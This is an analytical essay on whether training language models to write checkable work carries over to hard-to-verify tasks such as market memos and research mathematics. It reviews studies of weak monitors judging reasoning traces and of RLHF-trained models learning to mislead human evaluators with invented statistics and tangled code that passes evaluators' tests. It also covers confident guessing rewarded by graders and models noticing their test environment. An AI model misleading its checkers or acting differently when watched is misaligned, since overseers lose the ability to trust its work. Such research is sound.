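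*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out that a reader can click on a link to learn whether a model invented a citation. Finding out whether the cited report supports the 70% figure takes longer, and finding out whether the report is right can take much longer. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with checklists that models have verified, with items such as whether the facts are accurate and the logic is consistent. Checklists could leave the owners with fewer lines to judge for themselves, but he gives no measurements of how reliably models would fill them in. A checklist built from the memo's own claims might also miss a competitor that the memo never mentions.

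If the company goes ahead, the owners can check the forecasts against what happens, but one outcome is weak evidence. If the model gave stable prices a 70% chance and competitors then cut their prices, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Only a large collection of forecasts can show whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Such a record would help the owners decide how far to trust the model in general, but it would be less useful for judging whether this memo's reasoning was sound.

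The comparison with expanding at home matters most to the decision and is the hardest to check, because the company can spend the money only once. Similar firms that made the other choice would provide an estimate, but the owners would still have to judge how similar those firms were.

The one-in-five chance contains a forecast, but whether it is worth taking is a value judgment. Soundness can't be measured for a pure value judgment, because there is no right answer to test a verifier against. Readers can still ask that the memo state the judgment openly. A model could instead hide it in the discount rate, the rate at which a calculation marks down future profits, and the arithmetic would still pass every check.

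### Research mathematics

A mathematical proof, unlike market advice, is either valid or invalid, but checking everything a model writes can still be impractical. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that claim progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain issues.

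Some of the manuscripts contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) described a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen more, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) calls normal for frontier research. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that have not been verified in Lean, which are more than half.

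Experts can find such errors, but there are few experts for each problem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Models can now produce proofs faster than experts can read them.

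The shortage was visible earlier in the year during First Proof, a challenge in which leading mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level problems. OpenAI tried all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told Scientific American in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that checking was difficult because the models made mistakes that no human who understood the terms would make. For the second round, the organisers planned to hire anonymous reviewers, partly with donations from AI companies.

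Asking another model takes less effort, but someone has to decide whether to believe its answer. A mathematician writing in Information Age asked ChatGPT about at least one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That verdict might be right, but it cannot serve as ground truth.

Once a proof compiles in Lean, nobody has to read it to know that the formal statement follows, but someone does have to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this. Confirming the match is usually less work than checking the proof, because a statement is much shorter than its proof, but it needs a person who can read both the statement and the original problem. Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or important.

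Even a famous claim can take a long time to verify. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

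### Where the question of transfer stays open

If a domain lacks a verifier only because checking is expensive, developers can still test whether legibility carries over to it. A developer who can pay mathematicians to grade a few hundred written proofs can learn whether checkability training on school problems made errors in those proofs easier to find. Training on such proofs is harder to afford because it takes far more graded examples than a test does. Transfer would therefore still be valuable for work that is expensive to check, though less so if Lean proofs or cheaper graders covered more of it.

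A delayed outcome can also provide a grader if it arrives soon enough and the developer can collect many cases. The developer could grade forecasts of next quarter's sales within months, and forecasts of events that have already happened sooner. But the developer would probably replace the model long before the result of a ten-year strategy came in.

If people disagree about the goal, someone with the authority to choose can settle on one. A grader can then measure success at that goal, though people who preferred another will not accept its verdicts. It makes little sense to ask whether legibility has carried over to matters of pure taste, which involve no errors of fact, or to skills such as recognising faces, which involve no written argument to check for errors.

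The remaining claims have a right answer, but neither money nor waiting will reveal it in time to be useful. One example is the comparison between Brazil and the home market. Another is the claim in a safety assessment that an AI system has no hidden goal, if every expert who reads the assessment shares the same blind spot. Nobody can count the errors that readers miss in these claims, so evidence about whether legibility transfers to them has to come from related tasks that someone can grade. The less those tasks resemble the claims, the weaker the evidence is.

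## Readable work and checkable work outside mathematics

Like mathematics, law-school logic puzzles, graduate science questions, reading comprehension and programming have trusted answers, and several studies have used them to measure how well weak models or people can follow and judge what models write. None of these studies involved checkability training.

### Form, checkability and disposition

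Three things could carry over from checkability training. The first is a form of writing, such as ordered steps with stated intermediate results. The second is actual checkability, meaning that a weaker checker judges the work more accurately. The third is the model's disposition to try to expose its errors even when nobody will look.

A model can carry the form of readable work over to a new domain without making its work there easier to check. Suppose researchers plant a serious mistake in half of a hundred market memos, and a checker judges sixty of the memos correctly. If the model numbers its steps after the training and she still gets sixty right, only the form has carried over, although she may feel surer of her verdicts.

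Work can become easier to check without its author becoming more disposed to disclose problems. A bookkeeper whose employer requires a receipt for every payment produces accounts that an auditor can check. But she may attach the receipts only because of the rule, and if no rule requires her to report a customer who will probably never pay, she may not mention him. Similarly, a model that learned to give a page reference for every figure would make its figures easier to check, whether or not it disclosed errors that page references could not reveal.

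The disposition can also exist when the work can't be checked. An adviser who admits that she is least sure about the distributor tells the owners which part to examine, but if they know less about distributors than she does, they still can't tell whether she is wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues trained for checkability, not for the disposition. The prover learned to write both helpful and sneaky solutions, depending on its instructions. Researchers can detect a change of form by reading the outputs, and a change in checkability by comparing checkers' verdicts with the truth. To detect the disposition, they would need to know what the model does when it expects no check. Whether models behave differently in that case is a separate dispute.

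### Can a weaker model finish the work?

Roytburg and colleagues made the widest comparison across subjects. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models whose reasoning is openly available. The problems were 5,000 competition mathematics questions, 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, and 448 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions from GPQA.

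Their measure, transfer utility, is the accuracy of a weak model that has to continue from a partial trace. The researchers took a trace that had reached the right answer, gave a weak model the problem and the first three sentences, and let it carry on to an answer of its own. They repeated this with six sentences, then nine, until the weak model had the whole trace. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough guide to its size), and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. Write μ(*x*) for the share of problems that the weak models solve when they have the first *x* per cent of a strong model's traces. Transfer utility is the average

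$$\text{TU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x), \qquad X = \{2, 4, \dots, 100\}$$

If there were only four checkpoints, and the weak models solved 20% of the problems after a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 100% at the end, the score would be 55%. "Transfer" in this name refers to one model handing its work to another, not to a skill carrying over between subjects.

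A trace could score well just by stating the answer in its first line. To test for this, the researchers recomputed the scores using only the parts of each trace that came before the correct answer first appeared. The original and recomputed rankings of the 12 models had an average rank correlation of +0.84, where +1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Early answers therefore explained little of the ranking.

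More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, though the correlation across all 12 models was moderate (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, solving 81% of the problems, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were prominent exceptions, ranking third and fourth in accuracy and first and third for transfer utility. Trace length had a stronger correlation with transfer utility (+0.68). Longer traces tended to score higher, and the most concise models ranked in the middle or near the bottom.

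The rankings were stable across subjects. The correlation between rankings in two subjects averaged +0.81 and reached +0.88 for mathematics and logic. Changing the weak model also made little difference (+0.90). How a model lays out its reasoning therefore seems to be a fairly general habit, as one would expect if habits learned on mathematics spread to other work. But developers train such models on many subjects, so the habit could equally have formed separately in each. The stable rankings also don't show what would happen if a developer retrained one of the models on mathematics alone.

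### Can a weaker model find the errors?

Finishing a correct solution is a different task from noticing an error in one, so Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to read complete traces, some right and some wrong, and judge whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors on problems that most of the strong models failed. The others were correct traces that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered by inserting one plausible mistake and carrying it through to a wrong answer. The instructions for inserting errors gave the example of a shopper who buys four apples at $2 each and two oranges at $3 each. The altered version prices the oranges at $5 in total, so the bill comes to $13 instead of $14.

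The researchers scored the weak model, now acting as a monitor, on precision (the share of the traces it flagged that were wrong) and recall (the share of the wrong traces that it flagged). They then tested whether the monitor did better on traces from models with higher transfer utility. The table gives the correlations for Phi-3-Mini, with and without controlling for trace length.

| Subject | Wrong traces | Precision | Precision, controlling for length | Recall |
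|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Inserted errors | +0.90 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| Mathematics | Natural errors | +0.87 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Logic | Inserted errors | +0.82 | +0.73 | −0.32 |
| Logic | Natural errors | +0.66 | +0.45 | +0.59 |
| Science | Inserted errors | +0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Science | Natural errors | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

Each correlation rests on only eleven models, so a value below about 0.6 is not significant at the usual 5% level. In mathematics the correlation is strong, and for inserted errors it remains strong after controlling for length. The practical difference was large, with Phi-3-Mini flagging 73% of Kimi-K2's naturally wrong mathematics traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

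In the logic tests with inserted errors, the monitor raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility, but it did not catch more of the errors. In science, no link between transfer utility and the monitor's performance remained after the control for length. Kimi-K2 had the highest transfer utility in science, yet Phi-3-Mini flagged none of Kimi-K2's science traces with naturally occurring errors.

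The researchers attribute the science result to a gap in the monitor's knowledge. A monitor can recheck simple arithmetic or a step of formal logic, but it cannot tell from a trace whether a physical constant or a claim about an enzyme is correct, because the trace includes such facts without deriving them. Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right traces and on wrong ones) was between 0.54 and 0.57 in science and between 0.79 and 0.87 in mathematics, where guessing would give 0.50 in either domain.

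Transfer utility probably fails as a guide here for another reason too. A weak model that continues a trace does best by accepting it as correct, so a trace full of facts the model lacks will help it a great deal. A monitor has to question the trace, and it has no basis for doing so if it lacks those facts.

Even in mathematics, the result depended on the monitor. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.40 on the inserted errors, worse than guessing, and it caught fewer of them in traces from models with higher transfer utility (correlation −0.75).

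The study is correlational, and Roytburg and colleagues state that they did not show that raising transfer utility would make a model easier to monitor. They used no human readers and no open-ended tasks, so the study has no equivalent of the market memo. It would be discouraging if the pattern extended to memos, because the premises that matter most in a memo are facts about Brazil that a reader cannot re-derive from the text.

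They also checked whether existing reward models favour traces with high transfer utility. The correlations for individual traces were between −0.09 and +0.02, which is close to zero. Training a model's open-ended writing with reward models like these would put little direct pressure on the writing to be useful to a weaker reader.

### What a readability score leaves out

Other researchers measure something closer to plain readability and call it legibility. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores, each from 0 to 4, that a capable language model can assign to another model's reasoning. The legibility score measures whether a person could follow the reasoning, and the coverage score measures whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same output. By the paper's definition, legibility does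 not measure correctness, and reasoning can count as legible even if it is confused or explores wrong paths.

On difficult benchmarks, five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. The scoring model could detect gross failures, since the legibility score fell to between 0% and 50% when the researchers encoded the reasoning or rewrote it in a fictional language.

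Two of the five models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, also appear in the study by Roytburg and colleagues. Emmons and colleagues gave them legibility scores of 99.2% and 99.7%, too close to distinguish them. Yet in the Roytburg study, Phi-3-Mini flagged 81% of DeepSeek-R1's naturally wrong mathematics traces and only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The two studies used different problems, and Emmons and colleagues rated only reasoning that had led to a correct answer. That suits their purpose of warning developers if reasoning becomes unreadable or is no longer written out, but it means the scores don't measure whether a reader would notice a wrong answer.

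One of their scoring rules shows that reasoning can be candid without being checkable. A model that states in its reasoning that it picked a multiple-choice answer at random receives full marks for coverage, because the reasoning leaves nothing out. The reader knows exactly how the model reached its answer but has no argument to check.

### Wrong answers that become easier to believe

Readable writing does harm when it raises a reader's confidence without improving her judgment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. The experiment tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually involves training with a reward model, makes a model's answers better or only makes people approve of them more often.

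The study used two tasks with trusted answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

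The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
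|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators kept up their effort, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the outputs improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

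Training made the model's work harder to check on both tasks, but it made the arguments more coherent and the wrong programs harder to read. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to catch. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on following them and relied on their own tests. In one case, a program that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests passed every test its evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its structure was clear and the error was easy to find.

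Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the claim that the experiment shows what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the result may come from major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. When they corrected these problems in one of the three experiments, the one with general preferences, accuracy rose along with the reward.

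Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the programming result.

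The criticism greatly weakens the reading experiment as evidence about well-run training on answerable questions, but it may leave the experiment more relevant to domains without verifiers. A reward model that scores a market memo is in much the same position as one that scores an argument about a passage it cannot access. It can assess how the memo sounds but has no access to what competitors will do. The model that writes the memo usually has more relevant information than the reading model had, so the effect on memos could well be smaller.

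### When questions can replace inspection

A reader who can't check a whole argument could question the model about parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this gives the reader good reason to accept a claim. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a powerful prover convinces a limited verifier by answering its questions. Their version allows for a model that sometimes answers badly and a person who sometimes makes mistakes while checking.

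Their main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two overlapping sessions. In each round she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule contains a conflict, at least one requirement fails, and the model's answers cannot change which one she has picked. She rejects the claim if any check fails, and each pass is evidence for it.

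Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person carries the check out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check as she actually performs it is then at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

because a false claim is sure to be at risk only when she makes no mistake. If these values are the same in every round, a false claim passes *n* checks with probability at most *q̄ⁿ*. She accepts once this number falls to a limit she set in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds however cleverly the model adapts its answers. A true claim has to pass every check as well, and each round is another chance for a bad answer or a slip to sink it.

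The method can require many checks. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random check misses the conflict 99 times in 100. If the organiser also makes a mistake in one check out of ten, she needs more than 300 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take 200.

Questioning works much better when each check has a good chance of exposing an error. The paper's other example is a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers). A known test compares the two sides of the claim on randomly chosen inputs and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for one full multiplication by hand. Those figures depend on assumed rates of human error. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as the paper assumes, its risk falls to 3.4%,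 almost the same as for the five tests.

The guarantee therefore requires a claim that has a definite truth value and stays fixed during the review. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies, and the person must be able to do enough checks reliably in the time she has. Breaking an argument into small steps does not ensure that these conditions are met. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

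The owners of the appliance company could use the method on the market memo's citations. If they correctly check 29 randomly drawn citations and find none false, they can rule out, at the 5% level, that a tenth or more are false. They could not use it on the forecast that competitors will keep their prices up. If they ask why the model believes this, they will get a longer argument, but nobody knows how likely a false forecast is to fail such questioning. In the formula, *q* therefore has to be 1, so *q̄* is also 1 and satisfying answers add no evidence, however many there are. The paper treats such questions as clarification, which can help a reader decide what to check next. Its guarantees do not cover contested judgments, creative work or claims whose evidence is unavailable.

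The same paper reports simulations in which one language model questioned another. The questioner did not follow the protocol with its random checks, so the simulations do not test the theorems, but they show how much depends on the verifier's ability. On 198 science questions from GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had not changed, the answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% in the remaining cases. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of runs. This rose to 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet's defence should be convincing.

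Phi-3-Mini had scored close to chance on questions from the same collection. Haiku was more capable and could also ask questions, and the simulations don't separate the effects of these two advantages. They indicate that a weaker model can check science answers if it knows enough science.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the same pair did badly. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25.0% of its right ones. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro asking the questions, the verifier accepted 73.5% of right first answers and 36.9% of wrong ones. No people took part, so the human checkers' error rates, on which the theory depends, remain unmeasured.

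## The case that legibility carries over

Nobody has trained a model to write checkable mathematics and then tested whether people could check its market memos. Anyone who expects the memos to improve has to argue from neighbouring experiments, and the argument needs four premises:

1. Training on gradable tasks teaches a model a general way of working as well as the tasks themselves.
2. One habit of writing checkable work is simpler to learn than a habit that depends on whether the task is gradable.
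3. More varied training tasks make the habit reach further.
4. Traits that a model acquires on one kind of task spread to other kinds.

Legibility training would not make the memo clearer if the model had learned only how to do school mathematics, or if its habit of writing legibly switched off whenever no grader was present. The variety of training subjects matters because developers control it and could add subjects if mathematics alone were not enough. The precedents come from experiments on how other traits, mainly cheating and honesty, carry over.

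### Weak teachers and easy questions

Researchers were optimistic about this kind of transfer before current reasoning models existed. The 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues that Kirchner cited tested whether a strong model could learn from a weak teacher. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled the answers to language tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. With a small change to the training objective, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 and far above its teacher. It gained much less at predicting which chat replies people prefer, the task closest to judging a memo. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy questions often answered hard ones about as well as models fine-tuned on hard ones.

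Both teams measured accuracy on tasks with answer keys, and a model can become more accurate without its work becoming easier to check. Later work has also made the weak-teacher result less reassuring for reinforcement learning. Burns's GPT-4 imitated fixed labels, so it had no opportunity to exploit its teacher, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing a model toward whatever scores well. The convincingness-only prover in Kirchner's study and the programming model in Wen's both scored higher without being right more often.

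### A general way of working

*Where and What to Reward*, by Shangjian Yin and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, reports the most direct test of whether training on graded problems changes how a model handles open-ended requests. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Each run made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts, and only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward differed between runs.

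The prompts came from competition mathematics, a mixture of subjects with reference answers, and ordinary chat, such as a request for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The mixture was mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history. The reward came either from a verifier that checked the final answer or from a reward model.

The researchers tested every model on mathematics problems (MATH500), short programs (HumanEval) and two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For the open-ended requests, another language model compared each response with one from a GPT-4 model and chose the better. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model won, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval.

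| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

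An optimist can cite the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. It never received a reward for answering a chat request, yet it made 45% of the gain that chat training produced on AlpacaEval and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. Chat training also improved mathematics. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, and no reward in that run depended on a right answer, but the chat-trained model's mathematics score rose almost as much as the mathematics-trained model's. The improvement went beyond tidier answers, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the base model's MATH500 answers to about 20% after either kind of training.

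A sceptic can cite the same run, because its gains on open-ended requests soon levelled off. After five passes through the mathematics prompts, the model won 27.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and ten more passes added less than three points. Over the same period, the chat run rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. The chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell to 52.2% after further training on mathematics, although its Arena-Hard score held steady.

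The gains also look larger than they would for an assistant because training started from a base model. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base Qwen model's answers hit the 4,096-token length limit. After training on mathematics, only 3.2% did. A model that learns to finish its answers will win more comparisons whatever else it learns. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. The Llama model is small and improved less at mathematics too, so the training may have had less effect on it. Still, the Qwen model's large gain probably came in good part from learning how to answer at all, and a company would ask for a market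 memo only from a model that had already learned this.

The choice of judge changed the size of the differences but not their direction. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the math-trained model won 8.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons and the chat-trained model won 21.9%.

These scores measure how good a response seemed to a judge, not whether a weaker reader could find its errors. In Wen's experiment, people grew more approving of a model's work while becoming less able to check it.

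Yin's verifier also checked only the final answer, so it did not reward the model for legible working. If a way of working does carry over from this kind of training, it may be an illegible one, since Kirchner found that solutions became largely unintelligible late in training on answers alone. Yin's runs were short, though, and the solutions stayed close to their original length, so legibility may have changed very little in either direction.

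### Other lessons from an answer key

Some of the general habits that come with graded training would make a memo worse. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of factual questions to compare ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, the trained version was less accurate (10.0% versus 12.5%) and had a higher calibration error (0.684 versus 0.598), which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

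The results were better for a larger pair of models. DeepSeek-R1, trained from DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for V3. R1 was also more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both models attempted, but its accuracy was modest on those that only it attempted. Tu and colleagues stress that graded rewards are not the only cause. A 14-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating R1's reasoning left 102 questions unanswered, almost the same as the 103 for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

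The reward helps to explain the habit. Under RLVR a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, so a guess can raise the reward but never lower it. Yin's verifier for mixed subjects even scored a missing answer below a wrong one, giving −0.5 when it could find no final answer and 0 when the answer was wrong. A model that kept this habit when writing to the appliance company's owners might replace the memo's most useful sentence, "I cannot tell whether the three firms will cut their prices", with a confident forecast.

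Checkability training uses a verifier that reads the model's working, so it doesn't necessarily teach the same lesson. But Kirchner's helpful prover also received more reward for a correct answer than for an equally convincing wrong one, and its reward did not favour saying that a problem was too hard.

Tu and colleagues also review evidence that training on long reasoning, or on purely verifiable endpoints, can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, especially in long responses. Models tend to overfit to the few checkable instructions in their training and struggle with new ones. But they also cite a result in which training with verifiable rewards improved performance on a benchmark of 58 unfamiliar instructions. So developers can teach instruction-following this way, but they probably have to include instructions in the training.

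Reasoning on factual questions also differs from reasoning on mathematics in a way that a single general habit would not predict. Reasoning is *faithful* when it reflects how a model actually reached its answer, and *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports that this happens more often in mathematics and logic than in factual and specialist subjects. Models that lacked knowledge tended to make up plausible but misleading explanations. A model trained on plenty of mathematics can therefore reason faithfully there and still invent a justification for a claim about Brazilian retailers.

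### One habit or two

Checkability training contains only gradable tasks, so a model that always writes checkable work would earn the same reward as one that does so only on gradable tasks. The case that a model learns to always write checkable work therefore relies on a tendency of learning to settle on the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well.

A model that writes checkable work only on gradable tasks has to learn more than one that does so on every task, because it also has to recognise which tasks are gradable and learn another way of writing for the rest. If learning favours the solution that requires less to be learned, the model will also write checkable work on tasks without a verifier, such as memos, even if no one trained it on them.

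But checkability training starts with a model that has already been trained. If that model already represents whether a task is gradable, *d* is close to zero. It has also learned to write memos, so *r* is close to zero as well. The two habits are then about equally hard to learn. The conditional one may even be easier, because it doesn't change how the model writes memos.

In Yin's study, only the prompts with reference answers asked the model to put its final answer in a box, so a model could easily recognise a gradable task by the word "boxed". Training on these problems still changed how the base model answered chat requests, so an obvious cue does not guarantee that a model will confine what it learns to the tasks that carry it. More capable models may not need such cues. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about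 the environment in which METR was testing it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how quickly a model can learn a conditional habit when training rewards one. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on requests written in different styles. In one style, they rewarded a behaviour the model normally avoids. They penalised that behaviour when the same requests came in ordinary wording. Within 60 training steps, the behaviour rose from 8% to 82% of requests in the rewarded style. It barely changed on ordinary requests, though it rose somewhat in one similar style.

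Unlike checkability training, this experiment used a penalty that taught the model where the behaviour should stop. Kirchner's prover received neither a penalty nor a reward for legible writing outside mathematics, so an unconditional habit of writing legibly keeps some advantage, at least while checkability training is the only training.

Yin and colleagues note that developers often combine verifiable rewards on some prompts with a reward model on others. A model trained this way gets the most reward by treating gradable tasks differently from everything else. If the reward model prefers a smooth memo to one that shows its weak premises, training rewards that distinction, and the simplicity argument loses most of its force.

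### More varied training

Kirchner and colleagues thought that training on diverse domains might help legibility reach domains without labels. Yin's results give this idea little support when the reward checks only answers. Training on mixed subjects instead of mathematics raised the verifier-trained model's AlpacaEval score from 29.9% to 35.1% and its Arena-Hard score by less than two points. When the researchers ran another of their recipes with two random seeds, most scores differed by up to about two points, so only the AlpacaEval gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

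Training on far more data did not help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 230,000 prompts from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as Yin's model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

With a reward model, the AlpacaEval score depended heavily on the choice of prompts, rising from 34.3% with mathematics prompts to 47.8% with mixed subjects and 61.2% with chat. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters mainly when a prompt leaves room for responses to differ beyond the final answer. A competition problem leaves little such room compared with a question about economics. A verifier that compares final answers cannot detect differences beyond them, however many subjects it covers.

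The small verifier in Kirchner's game reads the whole solution, as a reward model does, so it could respond to differences in how a model argues. Broad checkability training may therefore work better than Yin's disappointing result for broad training with an answer-checker suggests. Nobody has tried it, and training the small verifier would still require known answers in every subject.

Training on a variety of gradable subjects also has limits when the aim is accuracy. Tu and colleagues cite an analysis in which training with verifiable rewards brought broader benefits in mathematics, code and science. Models improved meaningfully on tasks involving logic, simulation and tables, which are rarer in their initial training, when the training with verifiable rewards included those tasks directly.

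Experiments on honesty give the premise more support. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training models to take on an "honest persona" that detects problems in a model's behaviour. Using Gemma-3-12b and Qwen3-14b, the researchers trained the persona on some topics and found that it generalised well to others. They concluded that a sufficiently diverse set of training problems makes separate training for each type unnecessary. The exception was fabricated statistics, which the persona detected very badly unless its training had included them. The researchers suggest that a model may use a different internal process to tell whether it made up or recalled a figure than it uses to recognise misbehaviour.

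This exception is a problem for the market memo, because an invented market share figure is the kind of error an owner would want the model to expose.

Research on models' internal signals shows a similar pattern. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lying, worked well on each of them.

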